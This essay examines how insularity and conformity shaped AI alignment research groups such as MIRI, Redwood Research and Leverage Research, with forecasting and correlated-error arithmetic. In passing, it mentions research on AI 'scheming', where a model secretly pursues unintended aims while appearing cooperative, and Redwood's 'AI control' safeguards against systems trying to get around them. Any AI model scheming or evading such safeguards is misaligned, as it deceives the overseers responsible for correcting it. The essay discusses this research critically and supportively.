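The team also held back its disagreements. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood or taken a mistaken approach, and Kwa says this "conditioned us to express less disagreement with him." Kwa thought Soares could have talked him out of some of his objections, so staying quiet left Kwa's mistakes uncorrected as well as any Soares was making. Soares was not punishing anyone, and his distress was presumably sincere, but a leader can discourage disagreement without meaning to. This effect is probably strongest in a group whose members joined because they admire the leader's judgement.

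Near the end of the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and had once worked at MIRI. He pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for it to find easy discoveries they had missed. If a critic visits a five-person team two months into a year-long project and has a one-in-three chance of persuading it to stop, a few days of his time will save an average of about 17 person-months of work, a third of the 50 that remain.

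Kwa's teammates saw the year differently. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, said he had learned more in the following months than at any other time in his life. He found the secrecy basically reasonable. But he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and he thought poor communication had roughly halved its speed. Vivek Hebbar was still somewhat excited about a direction he said he would never have found without Soares. Peter Barnett placed himself between Kwa and Gillen. He thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising, but he also felt he now understood much better why alignment proposals fail.

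After skimming part of the conversation, Soares replied that Hebbar had asked him to mentor the team. He said he had been reluctant to spend much time on it, so they had settled for occasional attention, which neither side thought ideal. He added that the hopes driving the project weren't his. Kwa had wanted concrete problems, and Soares said that if he had seen a way to solve alignment through experiments on a small language model, he would have been doing them. He later said it would have been better to warn the team directly about how he argues. He had written a guide that offered other ways to talk with him, but nobody on the team asked to use them.

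This reply explains the rare meetings better than the silence. Kwa didn't think the team would have done better without Soares, because the point was to learn Soares's unusual way of thinking. Any group built around one person's ideas faces this difficulty, because the people best able to continue the work have absorbed the founder's outlook and are poorly placed to say where it is wrong.

### Hiring people who agree

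Another MIRI researcher, looking back mainly on its hiring from 2015 to 2017, wrote that it had reliably chosen people with a certain philosophical outlook and taste in mathematics. The researcher didn't think it had selected much for agreement about strategy, such as when powerful AI would arrive, and thought MIRI was more willing than most organisations to hire very clever people who seemed crazy. The researcher also wrote that interviewers who lack an objective test of ability end up using agreement as a substitute, which is one reason groups hire people who agree with them. Interviewers can reject candidates for mistakes they understand, but not for mistakes they are still making themselves.

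Suppose a group asks candidates ten hard questions about its field and hires the one who agrees with it most often, but its own answers are right on only seven. It will choose a candidate who shares all its opinions, including the three wrong ones, over a candidate who is right about all ten and therefore agrees with it on only seven.

The same researcher distinguished inventing ideas from choosing between them, as the dam team needs to. Like-minded colleagues can help with invention by building on one another's ideas without constantly arguing about the basics. They do more harm when a group has to decide which ideas are true. Kwa's team had trouble both inventing ideas and judging them.

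### Redwood Research

Redwood Research began in 2021 and took a more practical approach than MIRI, running experiments on existing language models. It received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy in its first two years, partly for an office it ran for other groups. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board.

In 2023, anonymous critics argued that Redwood hired almost entirely from the effective altruism community and had too few senior researchers. The most experienced machine-learning researcher on its staff had spent four years at OpenAI, roughly the experience of a new PhD graduate. The critics partly blamed this for Redwood's first big failure. Redwood had tried to train a language model never to continue a story with someone getting hurt, and its staff wrote in September 2022 that they had fallen well short.

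According to the critics, anyone familiar with the subject could have predicted this. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image-recognition systems withstand tiny, deliberate changes to a picture, and on a standard test the best system still classified fewer than half of the altered images correctly. Redwood had plenty of people with unusual opinions about the future of AI but no specialist to point out that hundreds of others had already tried something similar, which is an argument for hiring a conventional researcher. The critics did credit Redwood with bringing in experienced advisers afterwards and with dropping projects that weren't working.

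Redwood also worked on mechanistic interpretability. One of its papers traced how a small language model predicts which name should complete a sentence about two people. The group also developed a test for such explanations, in which researchers replace the network activity that supposedly doesn't matter with activity from other sentences. If the explanation is right, the network should perform just as well.

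Around December 2022 Redwood became sceptical of interpretability research, even as it was bringing in dozens of junior people for a short programme on it. It later concentrated on "AI control", designing safeguards that would work even if an AI system were trying to get around them. Interpretability meanwhile became more popular, which left Redwood with a minority view in a field that was itself contrarian. In September 2023 Kwa named interpretability and control as the two subjects that excited him most.

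### Was Redwood right about interpretability?

Others share some of these doubts. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has moved away from part of its interpretability work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

A company's decision to drop a project doesn't prove the sceptics right, because the project may only be slower or more expensive than the alternatives. Nor does it prove them right if a subject became popular because funders liked it, since the subject can still be worth studying.

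Whether a sceptic of 2022 was right depends on what exactly the sceptic doubted.

| What a sceptic might have claimed in 2022 | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Nobody will fully explain a large network within a few years | A complete account of how one such network works, published in that time |
| The research will produce nothing useful for safety | An AI company catching dangerous behaviour with interpretability tools |
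| Individual neurons are mostly impossible to understand | Most neurons in a large network turning out to have one main job |

Even these tests leave room for argument. A tool that translates a network's activity into text may be useful without explaining how the network works, so a sceptic could say it doesn't count. Researchers might also learn what each neuron does without being able to explain how billions of connections combine to produce a decision.

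Precise predictions would have made the sceptics easier to score, because two people who differ in accuracy might sound equally doubtful in conversation. Suppose a sceptic in 2022 gave a 20% chance to each of two events by the end of 2026: a full explanation of a large network, and a company using interpretability tools to monitor its products. If only the second happened, the sceptic's average Brier score would be 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% both times. A sceptic who gave 20% to the first and 80% to the second would score 0.04.

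Redwood's decision could also have been right even if interpretability proves valuable. A small non-profit might do more good by working on control while a large company with access to its own models pays for interpretability.

### Isolation at Leverage Research

Leverage Research shows what can happen when a group has hardly any outside criticism. It began in 2011 with ties to the effective altruism and rationalist communities, and much of its work was on the psychology of how people think and become more effective. In its early years, members lived and worked together in shared houses. An outsider criticised its first theory in 2012, and Leverage took the paper describing the theory off its website the next year. When another critic went through the paper in 2014, an employee replied that it was obsolete. Leverage published little research for years afterwards.

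Former members of Leverage thought they had made important discoveries. One senior member wrote that the work changed too quickly for anyone not closely involved to keep up. That may have been true, but it also meant that outsiders could not tell the group whether its discoveries were new or correct. The original project broke up in 2019. Leverage's April 2022 inquiry report covered members' experiences rather than whether their psychological theories were correct.

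Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, has a $100 charity bet with a critic on whether a Leverage paper based mainly on research from before 2019 will collect 100 citations by October 2032 from people who never worked there. The bet at least provides a test of the group's work, though agreeing on one in 2012 would have been much more useful. Citations are a crude measure of truth, but they would show that people outside the group had found a use for the work.

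### Talking apes and scheming AI

The same problem can affect a whole field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (secretly pursuing aims the developers didn't intend while appearing to cooperate) with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers loved their animals, collected striking anecdotes, and readily interpreted a few signs as a sentence. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky could form sentences. After studying the videotapes, he reported in 1979 that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made.

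Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in research on AI scheming, including too much reliance on anecdotes and too little theory. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they add that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of people in a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. Such researchers may mistake a model's response to a confusing instruction for scheming. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk seriously, and their argument doesn't show that AI systems never scheme.

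Unlike Terrace, who had one chimpanzee and several years of tapes, an AI researcher can run the same model a thousand times and change a single word of its instructions. Researchers who study scheming can therefore correct their mistakes much more easily, provided that someone in their community wants to run the test that might disprove the result. Terrace's story is encouraging in this respect, because he was a believer who found the mistake himself by checking the record.

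### Speed, trust and a shared blind spot

The publication Transformer describes a field in which the same people fund, hire, review and befriend one another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Many researchers post their results on LessWrong, a rationalist website, rather than submitting them to academic conferences. To join its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, they must win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Researchers who study language models at universities complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore their work and then reinvent it. Transformer has its own tie to the field, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

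Closeness among researchers has advantages. Alex Altair, who recently chose members for a small research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to assess someone he already knows than a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Academic review is also sometimes poor, and some overworked reviewers give the papers to ChatGPT.

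Outsiders also had trouble understanding the field's questions. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* points out that even giving an AI an instruction in plain English once made little sense to machine-learning researchers, who expected to specify a system's goal through a reward function. A group might have had to wait years for these researchers to understand it.

The cost of closeness is that people who learned from the same sources tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* equally accurate people make errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent people:

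*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and an eleventh from the same circle adds almost nothing. An equally accurate outsider with independent errors would raise the figure to 2.8, but only if the group gives that person's estimate about 35% of the weight, as much as five or six existing members combined. Few groups would give a newcomer that much influence, and if the outsider gets one equal vote in eleven, the figure rises only to 2.2.

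Outsiders may be less accurate because they don't know the subject. Shlegeris could help Kwa's team with an afternoon of criticism partly because he had worked at MIRI and knew what the team was trying to do. But he also shares many of the field's assumptions, so he would be less likely to notice mistakes in them.

A contrarian group can become conformist because it attracts people who already hold its unpopular view and hears so many ignorant objections that it stops listening carefully to any of them. If 95 of every 100 critics have misunderstood the argument, ignoring any one critic is usually harmless, but a group that ignores all 100 will miss the five who found a mistake. Members who have accepted ridicule for a belief may also be reluctant to doubt it in front of one another. On his podcast with Greenblatt, Shlegeris says that rationalists sometimes apply a kind of purity test, treating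 people who care about the distant future as less serious if AI takeover isn't their main worry.

In a group built around a minority view, the useful dissenter may be someone with mainstream views. In 2016 Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI had very little practical experience of machine learning, apart from one recent recruit. An engineer who had trained neural networks for ten years and doubted that agent foundations would help would have been a contrarian at MIRI, though unremarkable at a university. That engineer would probably have done badly in an interview that rewarded agreement.
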